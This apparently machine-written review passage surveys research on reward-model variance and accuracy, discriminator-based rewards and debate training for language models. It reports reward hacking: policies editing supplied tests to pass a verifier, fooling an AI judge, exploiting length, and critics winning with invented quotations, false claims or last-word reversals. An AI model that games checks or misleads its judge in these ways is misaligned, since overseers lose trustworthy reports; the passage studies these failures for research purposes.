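The paper's rank correlations imply the order of the six reward models after one epoch. The 50% model raised the ground-truth reward most, followed by the 75%, 100% and 25% models, then the low-variance ArmoRM, and last the 0% model. The 50% model had neither the highest variance nor the highest accuracy. The low-variance ArmoRM also beat the 0% model, which had almost three times its variance, so accuracy mattered as well.

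### How well the result holds up

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B. The table shows correlations after one epoch. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of pairs.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in the reward used for training | Variance and ground-truth gain | On-policy accuracy and ground-truth gain | Variance–accuracy average and ground-truth gain |
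|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground-truth model | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Variance predicts fairly well how fast the policy raises the reward it trains on, which is the subject of the first theorem. It predicts the ground-truth gain much less well in the reruns, and in one of them on-policy accuracy does better. The average of variance and accuracy is the best predictor in every row. The five trained reward models in the third row had similar variances, from 0.685 to 0.755, which may explain why variance predicted poorly there.

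Another test used four public reward models and six policies, with one pass over the training prompts. The table shows the gain in ground-truth reward.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
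| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Each of the three smallest policies did best with a different reward model, as the third theorem would suggest, although the winner's lead for Pythia-1B is within the noise. The three larger policies all did best with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. The best reward model can therefore depend on the policy, but it doesn't always.

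RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy for all six policies. Every policy increased its training reward most when trained on RM-Gemma-2B, but four of the six made their smallest ground-truth gain with it.

*p1* (2026) found a similar pattern in policies trained to write system prompts for another model. The researchers trained on each of ten competition mathematics problems separately, and the improvement on a problem rose linearly with the variance in reward between system prompts.

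### Where accuracy matters more

The theorems concern how quickly a policy improves, and longer training can change which reward model does better. In the main experiment, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner with learned reward models than with ArmoRM, and in long runs it can fall because of reward hacking. The accurate reward models also moved the policy less from its starting point for the same ground-truth gain. So a less accurate model's early lead is mostly useful when training is short.

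Variance doesn't matter for *best-of-N* sampling, in which the policy writes N outputs and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best output, however small the gaps. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward model accuracy, strongly predict how well reward models do at best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, *RewardBench 2* found that it also matters whether the policy and the reward model come from the same family of models.

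A reward model can do well at best-of-N and still be unsafe to train against. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well at best-of-N, but two of them soon led to reward hacking under PPO. Those two were too inaccurate on the outputs that training led to, and more variance would not have fixed that.

### Errors that speed up learning

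A learned reward model can sometimes train a model better than the ground truth, and one explanation is that its rewards have higher variance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) offers another, based on which outputs the reward model gets wrong.

In the tabular case, the logit of y changes at the rate π(y)(r(y) − r̄), so a common output that is slightly better than average can gain faster than an excellent but rare one. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer (true reward 0) 9% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 90% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time, for an average reward of 0.46. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.54 = 0.0054, so the excellent answer becomes rarer at first. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay near a mediocre output arbitrarily long.

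Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0. The average reward falls to 0.01, and only the excellent answer's logit rises, at a rate of 0.0099. The policy comes to prefer the excellent answer in less than half the time, even though the error lowers the reward variance from 0.023 to 0.010. A reward with lower variance can therefore train the policy faster if the lost variance came from rewards that pushed the policy towards mediocre outputs.

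Other errors have little effect, such as those on outputs that the policy almost never writes. An output's exact score also hardly matters if it is below the policy's initial average, because training usually makes that output rarer anyway. Shang and colleagues used these results to design accuracy measures that give harmful errors more weight. The new measures usually predict the outcome of training better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

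For the same reason, giving partial credit to avoid a flat pass-or-fail reward can slow training. Shang and colleagues show that this can happen if the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

### Ways to raise the variance

Multiplying all rewards by a constant c multiplies their variance by c² but adds no information. When the variance is low, sampling noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and rescaling the rewards increases the signal and the noise equally. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

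Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which is a stronger form of rescaling because the factor differs between prompts. This would largely cancel the factor of 0.001 in the low-variance version of ArmoRM, which trained the policy most slowly in the main experiment. That version would then train a policy about as well as ArmoRM itself, because the gaps between its rewards are tiny but contain no errors.

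Small differences between a learned reward model's scores are less trustworthy. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem for image generators, where common reward models such as CLIP give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt. After the division, the generator trains mostly on spurious differences, and its score keeps rising while the images get worse.

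*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the rewards within each group to make their variance as high as possible, while keeping the group's average, staying within fixed limits and never reversing the order of two outputs. The best outputs get the upper limit, the worst get the lower limit, and any outputs in between share a single value. For example, if four equally likely outputs have rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the limits are 0 and 1, the new rewards are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0. The gap between the top two outputs grows from 0.1 to 0.4, but the bottom two now have the same reward.

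In tests on a Pythia policy with two public reward models and four runs each, this version of GRPO reached a higher ground-truth reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. The improvement is more likely due to the change in the relative sizes of the gaps than to the variance itself, which GRPO divides out again. The method preserves an average that weights each output by its probability under the initial policy. For long texts these probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a single output may determine nearly the whole average.

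Training the reward model on better data can add real information. In the main experiment, replacing all the off-policy pairs with on-policy pairs roughly doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630, and raised on-policy accuracy from 0.587 to 0.660, but lowered off-policy accuracy from 0.762 to 0.630. An even mixture of the two kinds of pairs gave the largest ground-truth gain after one epoch. Where the policy had first trained on UltraFeedback responses, changing the proportions made little difference to the variance, presumably because the two kinds of pairs were already similar.

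Razin and colleagues also suggest training reward models to leave a larger gap in reward between the better and the worse output. The gap also depends on the type of reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit reward models, which add a scoring layer to a language model, with implicit ones, which compute the reward from the language model's own probabilities. On held-out mathematics problems, both types were 97% accurate, but the average gap was 1.60 standard deviations for the explicit models and 1.38 for the implicit ones. After training on general chat, the implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code, at 72% against 62%, but still had smaller gaps. These gaps are between benchmark responses, so they are only indirect evidence about the variance in reward over a policy's own outputs.

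A developer can also keep the reward model unchanged and choose prompts on which the policy's outputs already differ. *MMR1* (2025) does this for models that reason about images and text. Its justification, a counterpart to the first theorem, is that for the simplest policy-gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is highest when half of the attempts succeed. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) steers training towards this success rate. A 14-billion-parameter model matched the baseline's best score after 170 steps instead of 300, and a 32-billion-parameter model came within measurement noise of the baseline's best score after 290 steps instead of 410. The reported noise comes from repeated evaluations of the same checkpoints, so it doesn't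 show how much the speed-up would vary between training runs.

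## Detectors of human and expert writing as rewards

Training a reward model requires comparisons between pairs of outputs, while training a discriminator requires only samples from the policy and examples of good writing, which already exist in large numbers. Rewarding the policy for resembling those examples appeals to developers because human writing has qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as a natural tone or, in code, edits that change only the faulty line. But human text also differs from model text in many ways that don't matter, and the discriminator is trained to use any difference that separates the two.

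### Length and other shortcuts

Suppose human stories average 600 words and the policy's stories average 1,000, each with a standard deviation of 200 words. A discriminator that uses only length then has an AUC of about 0.92. Given eight drafts for one prompt, it gives the highest score to the shortest, regardless of quality. Formatting habits and favourite words offer similar shortcuts. They appear in almost every text and are easy for a network to detect, whereas judging whether an ending works requires following the whole story.

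*Limitation Learning* (Kasmanoff and Zalkikar, 2025) reports a crude version of this in a very small model that learned to reply to lines of film dialogue in at most five tokens. The replies with the highest rewards often combined a word with a question mark, and those with the lowest were often only question marks. A few random strings of tokens also got high rewards.

For story writing, Damani and colleagues compared their usual discriminator, which read only short descriptions of the stories, with one that read the full stories. The rest of the training loop was identical. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, wrote each description under five headings (plot and structure, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality), with at most three sentences per heading.

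The discriminator that read full stories relied on their length, so the length of the policy's stories oscillated widely during training, and the policy received less reward from the separate judge model that compares its stories with human ones. When the discriminator read descriptions instead, training was more stable and the judge's reward was higher.

The oscillation probably comes from refitting the discriminator. If human stories are longer than the policy's, longer drafts score higher and the policy starts to write more. Once its stories are longer than the human ones, the refitted discriminator treats length as a sign of the model, and the policy writes shorter ones. Rewards in such a run still vary, perhaps widely, because drafts of different lengths get different scores, but the policy learns about length instead of storytelling.

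The descriptions may help for two reasons, which the comparison doesn't separate. They are all short and all in Gemini's words, so they hide most of the story's length and vocabulary. They also contain Gemini's opinion of the story, because the prompt asks it to identify plot holes and to assess originality and emotional impact. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a second model's judgement of quality. (The prompt also asks whether the story is concise or repetitive, so a little information about length probably gets through.)

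### Human-likeness as a second reward

Damani and colleagues call their method VARL. As in the story-writing loop, the reward is the discriminator's probability D if an output passes a verifier and 0 if it fails. They tested it on three tasks and also trained policies on the verifier alone and on the discriminator alone.

| Task | Verifier | Success before and after VARL | Verifier alone | Discriminator alone |
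|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Unit tests | 50% → 65% | Similar accuracy, but rewrites whole programs | Small edits, no gain in accuracy |
| Writing stories | A judge model prefers the story to a human one | 2% → 22% | Slightly higher win rate, but less varied and less human-like | Close to human style, small gain in win rate |
| Arithmetic puzzles with editable tests | The submitted tests | 20% → 60% | Edits the tests instead of solving the puzzle | Little cheating, no meaningful gain |

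The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each with a human fix, and measured the size of a fix by the number of tokens it inserted or deleted. The researchers prompted every model to correct the code and not rewrite it from scratch, but the policy trained on the verifier alone still learned to rewrite it. VARL reached a similar accuracy with edits about as small as the human ones. Because the human fixes came without any reasoning, the researchers removed the policy's reasoning before showing its code to the discriminator. Otherwise the discriminator could have identified the policy's code every time by the reasoning attached to it.

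For stories, GPT-5.5, a stronger judge than the one used in training, measured the final win rate, so the result was less likely to reflect only the training judge's preferences. GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories per method on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. More than half of the stories from verifier-only training had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. The mix of features in VARL's stories was much closer to that of human stories.

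Training with only the discriminator's reward changed the policy's style but hardly improved its success at any task. Damani and colleagues point out that the small size of an edit is directly visible in a human fix, while the fix's correctness is only implicit. If the discriminator had learned to recognize correct code, its score would have worked as a verifier and accuracy would have risen. So a discriminator can be good at spotting the policy's code but unable to tell its working fixes from its broken ones.

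### How the two rewards interact

Damani and colleagues train the discriminator only on outputs that pass the verifier, because a failed output gets zero reward whatever its discriminator score D. The discriminator therefore can't rely on mistakes alone to tell the model's outputs from human ones.

Multiplying the rewards can make them equal or nearly equal across a group in two ways. If only 2% of stories pass the judge, a group of eight drafts has an 85% chance of containing no pass, and then every reward is zero. (The 2% figure comes from GPT-5.5, so the pass rate with the training judge may have been higher.) A confident discriminator can also weaken the verifier's signal. Passing raises a story's reward by 0.5 if D is 0.5, but by only 0.02 if D is 0.02. Their system doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the smaller gap leads to a smaller update. This gives them a practical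 reason to pause the discriminator's training when its accuracy is high.

In the arithmetic task, however, confident rejection is useful. The policy has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return two files, one with its solution and one with the tests. The verifier runs whatever tests the policy returns, so the policy can pass by editing the tests, which it should leave unchanged. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained this cheat. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator recognized it as typical of the policy.

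The formula for an ideal discriminator supports this. Suppose the discriminator looks only at whether an output cheats, and a share h of the policy's passing outputs cheat. A cheating output then gets D = 0.1/(0.1 + h). When h is 90%, a cheating output gets 0.1 and an honest one gets 0.9, so the policy has a strong incentive to return to honest solutions. This incentive disappears when h falls to 10%, the rate of cheating in the demonstrations. The measured rate ended at 1%, so the calculation doesn't explain the whole effect. But it shows that the discriminator can give cheating a very low score while rewards still vary within the group, as long as the group also contains honest solutions that pass.

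Adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixing but much worse here, because a cheating output still gets the verifier's full point. Penalizing drift from the starting model didn't help either. With the verifier as the only reward, Damani and colleagues tried three strengths of this penalty, including zero, and more than 96% of outputs cheated at each strength. The penalty compares token probabilities, and an edited test file can reuse most of the starting model's usual tokens.

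### Separating two sources and ranking one

PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, uses much simpler discriminators. Each is a logistic regression on the eight features described earlier, their squares and their pairwise products. Because there are so few inputs, the researchers can see how each feature affects the reward.

The discriminators had AUCs of 0.833 for adult users and 0.910 for children, but their picks from 16 responses by the same model won only 54.1% and 62.7% of comparisons. If the discriminators' scores and the judge's assessment of quality are both normally distributed, these win rates correspond to correlations between the two of only about 0.08 and 0.24 within a prompt.

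A control experiment suggests that much of the AUC came from recognizing which model wrote a response. Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write both sets of responses, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one with neutral instructions. The AUC was then 0.676, down from 0.875 in the original comparison with both audiences combined. Features that identify the smaller model may appear in all 16 of its responses or vary between them for reasons unrelated to quality. Either way, they raise the AUC without helping to pick the best response.

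Wiliński and colleagues attribute the gap to the 16 responses being too alike. This probably explains part of it, even though they used eight versions of the prompt and several sampling temperatures to get variety. However, the judge compared every pair in both orders and made the same choice both times for 85.5% of the adult pairs and 79% of the child pairs. The responses therefore seem to have differed enough for the judge to have a consistent preference, which the discriminator's ranking often didn't match. Having the judge pick from the 16 would show how much a perfect ranking could have improved the results.

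A more direct check is to measure how well the discriminator ranks generated answers during training. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) does this for a system whose only reward comes from a discriminator that distinguishes reference answers from generated ones. The paper tracks both the discriminator's accuracy and the correlation between its scores and the errors in the generated answers. If accuracy rises while this correlation weakens, the discriminator is getting better at recognizing the policy's answers, but its scores are becoming less useful for training.

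### Training against a refitted detector

Wiliński and colleagues also used PARED's discriminators as the reward in reinforcement learning, refitting them on recent outputs throughout training. They tested two small policies, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF chat prompts, and tested Qwen on UltraFeedback prompts as well. Each run began from either the original chat model or a version that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the 4,000 demonstrations. The win rates below are against the original chat model and exclude ties, so a run that begins from that model starts at 50%.

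| Policy and prompts | Starting point | Discriminator's AUC, first → last | Win rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | Original | 0.831 → 0.684 | 50% → 72.1% |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | SFT | 0.522 → 0.539 | 79.0% → 85.8% |
| Gemma, HH-RLHF | Original | 0.810 → 0.796 | 50% → 51.7% |
| Gemma, HH-RLHF | SFT | 0.531 → 0.519 | 50.1% → 61.8% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | Original | 0.723 → 0.639 | 50% → 71.7% |
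| Qwen, UltraFeedback | SFT | 0.610 → 0.579 | 56.1% → 66.6% |

A discriminator's AUC did not reliably predict whether it would be a useful reward. Gemma's original version barely improved against a discriminator with an AUC of about 0.8. All three policies that began from SFT gained 7 to 12 percentage points, even though two of their discriminators could hardly tell the policy's responses from the demonstrations. These are single runs with one judge model, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the two Gemma runs are hard to reconcile with the idea that how well a detector classifies determines how much a policy can learn from it.

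A discriminator that performs near chance can still provide a useful reward, partly because its inputs include the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. To test whether these scores alone were enough, Wiliński and colleagues trained policies directly on the average of the two. For Qwen after SFT, this gave a win rate of 73.8%, compared with 79.0% for PARED, so the weights that the discriminator had learned from the demonstrations helped. For Gemma after SFT, the average did better than PARED, with a win rate of 75.9% against 61.8%.

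The discriminators used only eight features, but the policy still learned to exploit one of them, length. In one run, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once and froze them. Both gave length a positive weight, and Qwen's average response grew from 574 tokens after SFT to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's response outscored the expert's in about 92% of random pairs.

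In a matching run, refitting the detector kept the average length at about 648 tokens and raised the final win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. Once length was removed from the features, refitting made little difference, and the win rate was 84.6% with it and 83.7% without. Developers can therefore remove a shortcut they know about from the detector's input, while refitting may also catch shortcuts they haven't noticed.

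### Comparing each answer with an expert's

A detector can also compare the policy's answer with an expert's answer to the same question. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trained policies this way with a method called RARO, in which one language model serves as both policy and critic. The critic writes out its reasoning about the two answers, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

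The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and, in the mathematics experiments, 0.55 for declaring a tie. A tie therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the critic is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The policy gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The policy's reward never includes a check of whether its answer is correct.

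| Task and model size | Before training | SFT on expert answers | RARO | Training with a true verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath problems, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, win rate against human poems, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

On the arithmetic puzzles, RARO performed nearly as well as training with a verifier, whereas Damani and colleagues' discriminator alone gave no meaningful gain on a similar task. The tasks and models differ, but the reasoning of RARO's critic is a plausible explanation for the gap. A critic that works through the arithmetic can find errors in the policy's answer, so its verdicts depend on correctness as well as style.

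Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Without the critic's reasoning, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as SFT. The critic could no longer distinguish between answers and declared a tie every time, so every answer got a reward of 0.6. The average reward looked good even though the policy learned nothing. This is a documented case of a completely flat reward, but the critic was too weak rather than too strong.

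In the full method, about 70% of the critic's verdicts also ended up as ties, but the remaining 30% gave the policy enough to learn from. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy to 38.6%, a drop not much larger than the measurement error. Showing the critic one answer at a time made the rewards much noisier and lowered accuracy to 36.9%. When the critic was trained without a store of earlier answers, its reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and its verdicts too ended up as nothing but ties.

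A very strong critic would create the opposite kind of flat reward, in which every answer gets 0. RARO is especially prone to this because it draws a single verdict for each answer instead of using the critic's probability. Suppose the critic has a 2% chance of mistaking each answer in a group of 16 for the expert's, and otherwise identifies the expert's correctly. All 16 answers would then get 0 about 72% of the time, and in the other groups, luck would largely determine which answers were rewarded. Averaging several verdicts per answer would reduce the noise but require running the critic more often. Cai and colleagues do this only after training, when they use four votes per pair to choose among finished answers.

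In Cai and colleagues' experiments on poetry, where no single answer is correct, the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated during training. The policy's score on held-out prompts also oscillated, though it rose overall. Cai and colleagues compare this to image generation, where a powerful discriminator can overfit to temporary quirks of the generator, but they add that some of the oscillation may reflect real ambiguity about which poem is better. They don't report that the critic became too strong to train against.

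## Critics and judges in debate training

In Cai and colleagues' method, the critic compared the policy's answer with an expert's and gave the verdict itself. Debate training splits this job between two models. A critic argues that an answer is wrong, and a judge decides whether the critic is right. A judge that is too weak to find an error may still recognize it once the critic points it out, so developers hope to use debate to train models that are more capable than the judge.

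### The game and its rewards

A *generator* answers the prompt, the critic reads the answer and writes a critique, and the judge reads both and votes for one side. The generator's reward r is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The same policy usually plays both generator and critic, with different instructions for each role.

Three properties of such a game are easy to confuse. The *judge's accuracy* is how often the verdict matches the truth. The *critic's win rate* is how often the judge rejects an answer, rightly or wrongly. The *grading* of the verdict is the number of values r can take, from just 0 or 1 to a fine scale. The table shows possible rewards for four answers to one prompt, two of them correct. In the last row, the judge votes eight times on each answer, and the majority vote is its verdict.

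| Situation | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer C | Wrong answer D | Right verdicts | Critic's average reward | Variance of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Critic always wins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Verdicts unrelated to the truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Critic wins every majority, votes averaged | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

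A critic that always wins gives the generator the same reward for every answer, even though the judge is wrong about half of the answers. The critic's own reward, 1 − r, is also constant, so the critic gets no training signal either. If only one answer in ten were correct, this judge would be right 90% of the time, but the rewards would still be constant. In the last row, the judge also rejects every answer, but correct answers get more votes than wrong ones, so the generator can still learn.

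A perfect judge gives every answer to a prompt the same reward only if all the answers are right or all are wrong, since the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. A small group of answers can also all get the same reward by chance. The probability that eight answers are all right or all wrong is below 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) therefore measures how many prompts are useful to GRPO as the share whose rewards vary within the group.

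Unlike a discriminator, a judge of correctness can be right without rejecting every draft. A perfect judge's rewards become flat only when the prompts are much too hard or easy for the policy.

### How finely the judge grades

A single accept-or-reject verdict is a noisy reward. If the judge accepts an answer half of the time, one vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of eight independent votes has a standard deviation of 0.18. Averaging doesn't change the expected reward, and it helps little when the critic is so strong that the judge rarely accepts any answer. If the judge accepts one answer 2% of the time and another 5% of the time, both get zero votes out of eight, and therefore the same reward, in 56% of cases.

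A developer can also read the judge's probabilities directly. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that taking only the judge's most likely score discards its uncertainty, so a judge that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure give the same score. Averaging all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, keeps the difference. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this average consistently agreed better with the correct evaluation than the most likely score did. It also found that when the judge writes out its reasoning first, it often puts so much probability on one score that the average is nearly the same as the most likely score. A judge that reasons may therefore grade less finely, even when its reasoning makes it more accurate.

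Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, chose a judge that answers with a single token because many solutions could have tied at five votes out of five if a reasoning judge had given five sampled verdicts on each.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict serves as the reward. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

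The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the average vote determined the rewards. For example, if six votes accepted an answer, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the policy for correct final answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
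|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and verified answers. It made a larger difference after accuracy peaked, keeping accuracy near that level. Without the critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy was learning to fool the judge. This makes a critic valuable in tasks without known answers, where a developer can't tell when to stop training.

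Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Unlike accuracy, it gives no credit to a judge that rejects everything, even when correct answers are rare. The correlation fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

The two-point difference in peak accuracy is uncertain because it comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one. The reported 99.9% probability that debate is better is overconfident, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Slower training could therefore explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

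A win rate can stay stable while both players are still learning, if they improve at the same pace. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues had generators play against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator improved against a fixed critic for roughly the first 40% of training, and the critic improved against a fixed generator for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they did not appear to be cycling through the same strategies.

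### Keeping the critic from winning every debate

These results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques became much longer and the critic soon won on almost all prompts, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in such runs. When the critic almost always wins, the generator gets nearly the same reward whatever it answers, which would explain why it stopped improving but not why it got worse. The few remaining differences in reward may have favoured worse answers, or training the critic may have damaged the generator, since they share weights.

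Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to going second. The critic can tailor its attack to a finished answer, while the generator has to write an answer that will withstand any attack. They want the critic to have some advantage, because after training they keep only the generator's first answer, and they want it to survive the strongest possible objections. They accept that the critic may lie, provided the generator's answers improve.

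Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on each critique, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. The critic's private reasoning, which the judge did not receive, had no limit. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy remained stable. A word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error to the judge.

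Changing the critic's instructions did not have the same effect. One version told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Both critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. They pointed out real gaps in the generator's reasoning, but also quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

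In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success restraining the critic. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on problems from MATH, an older and easier set, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In one version the critic spoke twice and went last. It learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and incorrect in its last, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the generator's accuracy on held-out problems kept rising and exceeded that of a policy trained without a critic.

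A high win rate for the critic therefore does not always stop the generator from learning. Wells and colleagues subtracted the average reward of eight debates on the same problem from each debate's reward, so a solution only had to do better than the others, as in the last row of the table of verdicts. But their plots show a single random seed, and Kenton and colleagues argue that the policy had nearly mastered the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it with a limit of 768 tokens per turn.

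### Critics that must prove their point

Another way to stop a critic from winning by persuasion is to check its claims. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one specific flaw, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an external validator tests the claim. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the flaw is real, and otherwise the generator does.

*RLAC* trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies this way. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks during training. A critic trained along with the generator also worked better than a fixed one.

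An honest critic can still be too strong for this kind of reward. Before training, the biographies contained about 12 false facts each. A critic that always found one would win against nearly every biography, so those with far fewer errors would get the same reward as the rest. A critic that picked a fact at random would pass a biography with a probability equal to its share of correct facts, which would give a noisy but finely graded reward. *RLAC* does not report that its critic became strong enough to cause the problem, but the problem would affect any task in which every output has some flaw and a single flaw loses the game. Counting the confirmed flaws would restore the differences in reward, but would require more checks.

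### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They then compared training without a critic, training with a critic, and a longer debate in which the generator could write a rebuttal. Both the judge's correlation with the truth and the generator's accuracy held up best with the rebuttal and worst without a critic. With the rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as in the ordinary debate with the full-strength judge.

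The rebuttal may have helped partly because the critic no longer had the last word. When the weakened judge saw only a critique, it was easily swayed by invented quotations and false claims that the generator had misread the problem. With a rebuttal, the judge focused more on the mathematics, although the generator had also started to use capital letters and accuse the critic. In preliminary tests with the full-strength judge, adding a rebuttal gave no advantage.

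A judge that is easily swayed by emphasis can still be hard to convince of the truth. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the generator and training only the critic, this time using the correct answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for arguments that led the judge to the right verdict, it improved slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy, or that its initial judgment was too hard to change.

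If the judge gives the same verdict whatever the critique says, every critique of a given solution earns the same reward, and the critic can't learn which arguments are better. The task was also harder than in an ordinary debate, because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

### When a critique improves the verdict

Running debates without training takes less compute and still gives some indication of whether a critic will help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of it acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, there was no critic and the proposer argued for its own solution. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask for the hidden rule behind a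 pattern of coloured squares. The score was macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
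| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

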